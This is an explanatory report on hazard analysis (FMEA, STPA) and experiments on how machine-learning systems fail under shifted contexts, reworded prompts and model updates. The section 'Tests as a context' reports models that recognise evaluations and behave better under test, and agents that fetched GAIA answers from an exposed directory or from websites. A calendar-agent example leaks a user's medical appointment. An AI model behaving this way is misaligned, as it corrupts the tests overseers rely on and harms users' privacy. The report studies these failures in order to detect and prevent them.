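*Planning for Mistakes* uses the example of a driverless train that traps a passenger in its door. For this to happen, either the vision system must miss the passenger and the pressure sensor must fail, or an operator must have overridden both. The vision system can fail through a wrong prediction, a broken camera or bad light, and the pressure sensor through a fault in the sensor or a software crash. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient for the harm, but would not be if any one event were removed. There are 3 × 2 = 6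 minimal cut sets that combine a passenger in the door with one of the three vision failures and one of the two sensor failures. A seventh consists of a passenger in the door and an operator override.

Designers can then add events that must happen before anyone is harmed, or remove events altogether. With a second pressure sensor, both sensors would have to break at once. If the door stays open whenever the sensor software stops responding, a crash no longer contributes to the harm, and the number of minimal cut sets falls from seven to four.

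The chapter recommends treating a model's wrong prediction as a basic event, because engineers can rarely say precisely why a model failed. The tree therefore shows that the train needs a pressure sensor whatever the model misses, but not which people the model will miss. It also starts from a harm that someone has already thought of. The chapter considers fault trees particularly useful for analysing accidents and anticipated failures, and FMEA better for finding new failures.

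### Looking for unsafe decisions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas, builds on her argument that accidents can happen even when no component fails. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines its terms for AI systems. A loss is the violation of something a stakeholder values. Analysts first name the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. For the hospital, one loss is harm that prompt treatment would have prevented, and one hazard is that a nurse believes a deteriorating patient is stable.

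The analysts then draw the control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or program that directs something else through control actions and receives feedback from it. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, which is its picture of the state of what it controls. In the hospital, the scheduler refreshes the index and the nurse calls the doctor. The summary is part of the nurse's feedback about the patient, and the nurse's process model includes the belief that the summary is up to date.

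Next, the analysts consider four ways in which each control action can be unsafe:

| | Scheduler refreshes the index | Nurse calls a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Summaries keep using old results | No call, although a result filed since the last refresh shows deterioration |
| Provided, but causes a hazard | The switch happens between the two look-ups, so the score and the notes come from different copies | A call about a result that the laboratory has since corrected takes the doctor away from a sicker patient |
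| Wrong time or order | The refresh runs just before the laboratory files its results, which then wait almost an hour | The call comes only after the next refresh |
| Wrong duration | The refresh stops before it has copied every ward | Does not apply |

A full entry names the controller, the action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. For example, the nurse does not call a doctor when a result filed since the last refresh shows deterioration, and so keeps believing the patient is stable. In the last step, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain such an action. Here the nurse's process model is wrong because the summary does not show when the index was last refreshed. From this scenario, the analysts derive a requirement, such as printing the time of the newest result on every summary, or checking the original record for newer results first.

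The list now includes the potassium result and the two look-ups that straddle a refresh, all of which involve interactions between working parts. The analysis also finds the failures in the first two rows of the FMEA. The note about another patient is not in the table, and would come up only if the analysts thought of it as a reason a nurse might not call. Unlike FMEA, STPA has no likelihood scores, so the hospital would need another way to decide which entries to deal with first.

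The hospital would not have learned from either method that its language model tends to skip blood results in a format that the laboratory introduced last month. An analyst could list "the summary omits an abnormal result" as a failure and add a safeguard, but would need experiments to trace the failure to the format. Both analyses also leave out the bed-planning office, because nobody knew to put it on the diagram.

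### Trials on machine-learning systems

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, but trials of FMEA and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) on machine learning are recent and small. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each method for ten minutes.

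The participants thought both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. They thought STPA was better at showing how a model fits in with the people and systems around it, and noted that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with the model. They doubted how well either would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Some said they could not judge whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's ratings hard to assign. One researcher had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is the starting point for STPA's control structure. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, so these were first impressions. Many wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before they would explore it. In a smaller study of eight interviews, Martelaro and colleagues had concluded that existing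 hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

For *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to software that generates images from text. To gather information, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software. They then applied each method separately to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its filters, and a film-maker's use of the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total.

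| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but this does not show that the methods are equally good, because the lists were deliberately incomplete and the same person led both analyses. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter for non-English text also removes new English words used by particular social groups, so the finished model might serve artists from those groups badly. As far as they knew, nobody had described this problem before. With STPA they also found two problems between teams that a test of the image model would not have revealed. The team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, and the product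 team received no feedback from the filter that checks finished images.

*From Silos to Systems* extends the work to other kinds of model. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards. They concluded that the main steps still apply but need adapting where a model is opaque, acts autonomously or produces complex outputs. They knew some of the systems better than others. The lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months about the insulin system, while the sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published article and one preliminary meeting with the model's developers.

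In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for a highly capable model and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the outline had not spelled out. The outline did not claim to be exhaustive, and Mylius acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the steps to agents, which are language models that choose and use software tools. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, mentioning the appointment. Every tool has worked correctly, but passing one tool's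 output to another has leaked private information.

Doshi and colleagues start from what people value, such as the user's privacy, and turn each value into a possible loss and then into a requirement. They express the requirement as a rule that software outside the agent can enforce, for example that an email must not contain data that should be kept from its recipient. They checked a simplified model of the system with a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rule and found none with it. The guarantee depends on correct privacy labels and covers only hazards that somebody has already turned into a rule. The work had no human participants, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software for a real agent.

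### Whether the lists predict failures

None of these studies counted how many later failures the analysts had listed. Rismani and colleagues, who studied image generators, explain that their analysis is hard to validate because it concerns events that have not happened yet, so they compared their findings with the published literature. That comparison can show that a listed failure is plausible or new, but not that it will occur.

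The nearest thing to a count comes from a pilot study at Google, which Mylius reports. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service and identified defects. If they had done the analysis at the outset, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for the effort involved, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of a service, not the behaviour of a learned model.

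To measure directly how many failures an analysis anticipates, the analysts would have to finalize their list before deployment. Over the following year, other people would record the system's failures and match them to the list. If 12 of 20 failures were on it, the analysis would have anticipated 60%. This figure would need careful interpretation because it would exclude the most useful entries, the hazards that the team fixed before they caused failures. Comparing the result with that of a second team, given the same hours but no formal method, would show how much the method contributed.

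Advocates argue that the methods expose interactions that tests of a model miss, and the findings about late requirements and the calendar agent support this. Mylius adds that STPA does not assume that something breaks, so analysts can find hazards in processes that run as designed. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah et al. (2026) collected real faults and found that failures in agentic systems rarely stay within one component, which suggests that such a method is needed. Past cases can also supply entries for a new list, and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 1,593 failure records. But the evidence supports only the claim that the methods produce plausible entries that a model test would not, and nobody has shown that they find most of the failures that matter.

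Critics point out that the results depend on the analyst, and users of the methods largely agree. Rismani and colleagues write that results can differ drastically with the scope, and that analysts' backgrounds and incentives affect what they find. An analyst who limited the hospital analysis to the software would never have considered the nurse's call. *Planning for Mistakes* accepts that no method is guaranteed to find every failure, but argues that a structured attempt is better than unstructured brainstorming or no attempt at all. This view is reasonable, though none of the trials compared the methods with brainstorming.

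Analysts also have to spend time revising their documents whenever the system changes significantly. Mylius expects the diagram of controllers to make revision easier, since it shows which control actions a change affects. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for some of the repetitive work, which adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and identifies hazards such as unlogged calls to the language model, and two results that come from different model versions without any indication that they do.

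Changing even one setting can make a list of failures out of date. Suppose the hospital uses its STPA table to decide to refresh the index every five minutes instead of every hour. A new potassium result now waits at most about five minutes to be indexed. But the assistant's two look-ups are 30 seconds apart, so the share of summaries in which a refresh falls between them rises from under 1% (30 in 3,600) to 10% (30 in 300). An analyst who had dismissed mixing two copies of the index as too rare to matter would need to reconsider.

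## Experiments that change the context

Experimenters can create a context and observe what a model does in it, whereas analysts who list failures in advance have to imagine the contexts that would cause them. In most of the experiments below, the researchers kept the model fixed, or trained several copies that differed only in the random seed, so they knew what had changed. The early results come from image models. With language models, researchers can also vary the prompt.

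### Copies of an image model under stress

To find out how much underspecification matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with different random seeds. They also repeated the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger model first trained on about 300 million images. They then ran every copy on two stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. ImageNet-C adds faults such as blur to the ordinary test photographs. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

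| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points and made the spread between copies more than 20 times as wide. A copy one standard deviation below the average gets about 17% of the pixelated photographs right, and a copy one standard deviation above it gets about 22%. A buyer could not have used the ordinary scores to choose the better copy, because those scores had no clear correlation with the scores on degraded photographs. BiT lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50 under every change except altered brightness, which lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points.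 BiT copies still differed from one another, and under altered contrast they differed more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

Less accurate models can disagree more, so a wider spread could just reflect a harder test. To check this on ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the copies' accuracy would vary if errors fell on them at random. The actual variation was larger than this estimate (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), while on ordinary photographs it was about what chance would produce (p = 0.203). Some copies were therefore systematically better than others at recognising objects in unusual settings.

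The same paper includes two medical examples. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes them as research precursors of medical applications. In one, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. Performance varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a comparison that accounted for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). On each of the four familiar cameras, two of the models gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well, but on the fifth, one model's probabilities matched clearly better than the other's. A clinic that bought the new camera could not have predicted this difference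 from the standard test.

The other medical example is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers on four skin types. The differences between models looked systematic for only one type (p = 0.03), and they present this result as exploratory. In four independent comparisons, at least one p-value would fall below 0.03 by chance about 11% of the time.

### Familiar and new sites

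Pixelation is an artificial change, but *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the context changes as it would in use, for example from one hospital, region or group of users to another. In one, models that look for tumours in microscope slides were right on 93.2% of new slides from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, and on 70.3% of slides from another hospital. In another, the accuracy of code-completion models on the names of functions and classes fell from 75.4% to 67.9% when the code came from unfamiliar projects. In a third, models that detect abusive comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on the demographic group they handled worst.

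A model can score low at a new site because the site is unfamiliar or because the cases there are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues trained models to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of European fields, then tested them on North American ones. Denser planting in the new fields could make the task harder even for a model trained there. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced some of the training images with images from the new fields. Accuracy there rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least that difference. The two tumour figures come from different hospitals' slides, so the 23-point gap between them may include a difference in difficulty.

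Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that other researchers had designed to make models robust to such changes. On the tumour slides from the new hospital, all three did worse than ordinary training. They helped only with the abusive comments, where the best method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. These experiments are evidence about the problem in 2020 and used models that are small by today's standards, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

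### The same request in other words

Changes to a prompt that would not matter to a human reader can alter a model's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy shifted by up to 76 percentage points on some models, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. A test that used only one of those two prompts could have made the model look competent or useless. In another experiment in the same review, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions could change which model ranked higher.

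Such figures are the largest differences researchers found, so they do not describe a typical change of wording. The effect also seems to have shrunk as models improved. He and colleagues (2024) put the same prompts into plain text and three structured formats, and according to *PromptResponse* (2026) the choice of format mattered less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. But *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models depend less on carefully written examples but remain sensitive to phrasing, the order of turns in a conversation, the requested output format and the available tools.

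Some of the remaining failures occur where one component passes its output to another. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, requesting answers in five formats and collecting 140,000 outputs. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models, largely because software could not extract the answer from some outputs. For example, a grading program that accepts only a single letter will count a correct sentence as an error. Such an error is weak evidence about the model's knowledge, but the system still fails if its next component has to read that output.

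### Agents on repeated runs and under changed conditions

The most complete recent measurements of agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026. The tests used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

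Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations, so that a question about the population of France's capital might end in "latest census pls". In other runs they made tools fail, or changed the tools' field names and date formats. Robustness to each change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its accuracy without it, up to a maximum of 1.

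Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the agents overall scores of 0.76 to 0.96 for handling rewritten instructions. An agent at 0.76 loses about a quarter of its successes when a user types carelessly. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and the error grows with every further step.

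On one set of tasks, the effect changed between two OpenAI models released only four months apart. The figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Robustness to rewritten instructions | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed tool formats | 0.894 | 0.919 |
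| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |

GPT-5.2 lost about an eighth of its accuracy when the instructions changed, and GPT-5.5 lost none on average. With only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 points of accuracy, so small differences mean little. A robustness of 1.000 does not mean that every task came out the same way, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. These losses are also not directly comparable with the early swings of 76 points, which measured the difference between the best and worst formats. Still, for models of this kind on tasks with few valid actions, careless wording has become a minor problem.

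Running the same task again remains a larger source of variation. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that roughly 5 to 7 of the 26 airline tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others under unchanged instructions. Someone who tested each task once would have recorded some of these as solved and others as failed, depending on the run.

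Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness wherever the supplier allowed it. The remaining variation can come from rounding in the calculations and from how the supplier's computers group requests when other customers are using them. Two runs that look identical to an auditor may therefore happen under different conditions. High consistency also doesn't imply high quality, since an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. This partly explains why the least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

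Nearly all the agents scored well when tools failed, but the test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of the faults would remain after these retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would meet a fault in about 2% of its calls. They note that their changes to the tools were also limited, and did not include reorganising a database or introducing a new version of a tool's interface.

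Across all 15 models, the researchers found only small improvements in reliability over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The pattern was much the same for the newest models, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers tried one set of supporting software for each set of tasks, and the overall score depends on how they weighted its parts, so the individual measurements are more useful to an auditor than the total.

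### Requirements missing from the prompt

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the information in it, so a better model can learn to ignore the wording. Often, though, a prompt leaves out information that users need. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel adviser whose prompt covers its task and friendly tone but doesn't mention visas. The adviser can follow every instruction and still send a traveller to a border without the required visa.

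Yang and colleagues measured how models handle such unstated requirements in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They used GPT-4o to draft possible requirements based on published prompts, likely failures and the mistakes of smaller models. For each task, they kept 20 requirements that at least one of three human judges considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and omitted from others. A script or a language model then checked the outputs against each requirement.

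On average, the three models in this experiment (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. Yang and colleagues count a model as guessing an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its outputs satisfy it anyway, and the models did so in 41.1% of cases. They guessed requirements about format 70.7% of the time, probably because developers train them to produce tidy text for everyone. They guessed conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations (such as warning travellers about the weather), just 22.9% of the time. These are also easy to miss in testing, because only test cases that meet the condition reveal the omission.

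The exact share of guesses is uncertain. The language model that checked outputs agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time, so its mistakes could put a requirement on the wrong side of the 98% threshold. The researchers also compiled the requirements themselves, and a different list could have given a different share.

The comparison between stated and unstated requirements is more informative, because it uses the same list for both. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt stated, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. After they controlled for conflicts between requirements, the difference grew, with 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. Suppose the language model in the hospital assistant has always included the time of the latest blood result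 in its summaries without being instructed to. Adding an unrelated sentence about drug doses to the prompt could make it stop.

Changing the model has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, keeping the prompts the same. Performance on a requirement usually held steady or improved after an update, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update between May and August 2024 made outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Developers who relied on skimmable outputs without writing that requirement down would probably have had no test for it.

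When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt, the models followed them less well, with a drop of up to 19%. The researchers had more success with software that chooses which requirements to state and leaves out those the model already meets, though it can only choose from a list that somebody has supplied. Their methods raised performance by 4.8% on average over other ways of optimising prompts, and one method shortened the prompts by 43%.

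The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may well follow longer instructions and guess more requirements. Within the study, o3-mini already guessed about a fifth more requirements than Llama 3.3. But a model can guess only what is common or what it can infer from its input. The hospital's language model could not infer from a patient's record that nurses on this ward read only the top line.

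### Tests as a context

Tests also differ from ordinary use. The hospital's test records might contain round numbers, no typing errors and patients with names like "Test Patient 4". If a model's behaviour depends on these differences, the test measures behaviour that the nurses will not see. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and in some experiments they behaved better when they had recognised a test.

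A model's ability to recognise a test invalidates the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 2% of all others. If it classifies 80% of the test cases as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. If it classifies no real cases as tests, the failure rate in use is 2%, about four times as high. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 0.48%.

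Researchers at Princeton University found several such problems in their own tests with GAIA. Some tasks came with files whose paths contained the benchmark's name, so an agent could tell that it was taking a well-known test. The correct answers were also in a directory that agents could open, and in many cases agents went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers hid the name, removed the answers from the directory and blocked common websites that host them. It is unknown whether the name alone changed any agent's behaviour. The researchers also found that a missing piece of software had lowered scores by making agents fail every task that involved a certain kind of spreadsheet.

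Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by using unedited records of real cases, including their errors and abbreviations. They cannot prove that no clue remains, so they also need to compare the test results with results from ordinary use. If the two differ, possible causes include the system recognising the test and a different mix of cases.

### The choice of contexts

All these experiments use contexts that researchers selected. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the change of site caused a large drop in performance. They left out other real changes they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including street scenes from different places and restaurant reviews by different users. This selection is sensible for a benchmark meant to help researchers develop better training methods, but it means that a drop in all ten datasets does not show that a new site usually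 causes one.

A deployed system's failure rate also depends on the share of cases affected, as in the maternity ward example. With the tumour figures from WILDS, accuracy would be 90.9% if one slide in ten came from a hospital like the new one, and 81.8% if half did.

The choice of contexts also determines which failures can appear. Groh cites Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The highest error rate was under 1% for light-skinned men and 35% for dark-skinned women. The benchmarks in common use contained mostly light-skinned faces, so this failure became visible only when the auditors built a test set with enough light-skinned and dark-skinned faces. They could do that because they already suspected skin colour mattered.

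Experimenters can also change a context without meaning to. Groh describes researchers who built new test sets for two standard collections of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They ran 67 models on one new set and 34 on the other, and accuracy fell by 3% to 15%. Neither sampling error nor any obvious difference in the photographs seemed to explain the drop.

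## Experiments that change the model version

To study an update, researchers give the old and new versions of a model the same inputs and compare the answers case by case. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 830. If the new version corrects 90 of the old one's errors, it must also get 60 items wrong that the old one got right. These 60 are negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 60 of 800, or 7.5%, even though accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

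Some papers divide by all items instead, which gives 6%. Neither figure can be calculated from the average scores alone. If the old version gets 800 items right and the new one gets 830, the number of items lost could be anything from 0 to 170, because the new version gets 170 items wrong and the old one could have got all of them right.

### Users who know the old version

People who work with a model learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with an online game. Workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a worker who always accepted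 earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could instead ask for an answer that was certain to be correct, but this earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn when to trust the AI.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors of a new kind, they did worse than workers whose adviser had never changed, because they had to relearn the pattern of errors. Workers in the game had no expertise of their own, whereas a nurse who can see the patient might notice a new kind of error sooner.

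Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, which is 1 minus the negative flip rate. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. One model that predicted deaths in hospital got better at ranking patients by risk, improving from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. This is an extreme case, because few real updates use 25 times as much data as the previous version.

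### The dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In the result that drew most attention, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June (reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Scientific American).

The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so a change of guess looked like a large loss of ability. On 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version did badly too. The commentary also objected to the programming test, because the newer GPT-4 had added text around its code and the researchers counted such answers as failures without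 checking whether the code was correct.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The composites were easier than those in the commentary, which had no prime factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. This could explain why the March version did well in one test and badly in the other. The June version had also stopped reasoning step by step when prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

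The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost an ability. The commentary agrees, but adds that this distinction does little to help developers whose prompts have stopped working. Whether text around a program counts as a failure depends on whether a person or software reads the answer.

### Fifty answers to each question

Comparing one answer from each version also makes it hard to distinguish the effect of an update from random variation. Suppose the old version gets an item right in 90% of runs and the new one in 60%. With one run each, there is a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) of seeing a negative flip, a 58% chance of seeing no change, and a 6% chance of seeing an improvement. If both versions get an item right half the time, a single comparison shows a negative flip 25% of the time, even though accuracy on that item hasn't changed.

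In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (August 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 tasks from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They gave every item to every model 50 times, and the requests to different models differed only in the model's name.

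They classified an item as reliably improved or regressed if its accuracy changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of items. They checked this procedure with a permutation test. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, split them at random into two sets of 50, and classified the item as if each set came from a different version. In every comparison, at least 95% of 1,000 shuffles produced no reliable changes, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes in the real data.

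| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
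| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six comparisons, by up to 7.3 points, but in each of them between 4.4% and 8.3% of all items regressed reliably. A deployer who looked only at the average would have accepted all six updates. In every comparison where the average fell, some items improved reliably. The gains were also uneven. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on SuperGPQA's easy questions and by 0.1 points on its hard ones.

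A hospital cannot use these shares to predict how many of its cases an update would damage. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and chose ones with many items that at least one model got right only some of the time. They excluded better-known benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, which had too few such items. The study also covers a single supplier, and 6.0% of the olympiad problems is only six problems.

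Xu and Wu simulated an ordinary test by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. Across the nine comparisons, 87 of the 202 reliable regressions appeared as negative flips. Another 88 negative flips appeared on items that had not reliably regressed, so about half of the flips were misleading. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found similar problems with small open models. For an update of Llama 3, single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable. The Llama update did worse than the previous version in physics, and an update of Qwen did worse in law, although both raised the average.

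### Flips and the components around the model

The strict score on IFBench fell 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but nearly all of the loss came from formatting. The strict score requires an answer to satisfy the instructions exactly as written. The loose score, which applies the same checks after removing some surface formatting, fell by only 0.04 points.

A person might not notice such a change, but it can cause software that reads the output to fail. Suppose a hospital program alerts a nurse if the first word of a summary is "CALL", and a new model version bolds the word by putting asterisks around it. The advice is the same, but the program no longer recognises the word and sends no alert. If the program ignored asterisks, the update would do no harm. The relevant score for a deployer is therefore the one its own software would give. The gap between the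 two scores narrowed from 6.3 points with GPT-5.4 to 5.1 with GPT-5.5 before widening to 9.0, so newer versions do not always get worse at formatting.

A negative flip in one component may also have no effect on the final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when each of three newer retrievers replaces a keyword search. When a new retriever missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases, mainly because the language model had already answered most of these questions wrongly. In the 79 cases where it had answered correctly, 76 answers became wrong. A low rate of newly wrong answers can therefore mean that the old system was already failing on these questions, rather than that the new one copes well without the passage.

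### Swapping the version of a grader

Search engines use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, which is cheaper than paying human assessors. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (October 2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested what happens when the grader's model version changes but its prompt stays the same. They used two sets of queries with passages that people had graded from 0 to 3. One prompt asked the model for a grade directly, and the other had it assess the passage against a list of questions.

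Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct prompt on the first set of queries. Under the prompt with the list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. An engineer who tested the update with only one prompt could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

For the direct prompt, Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of the old model's correct grades became wrong. This figure makes sense as a share of all query–passage pairs, but it can't be a share of the correct grades. The old model graded about 58% of pairs correctly, so losing 28% of those would lower agreement by at most 16 points, and it fell by about 21. If the figure is a share of all pairs, the update made nearly half of the correct grades wrong.

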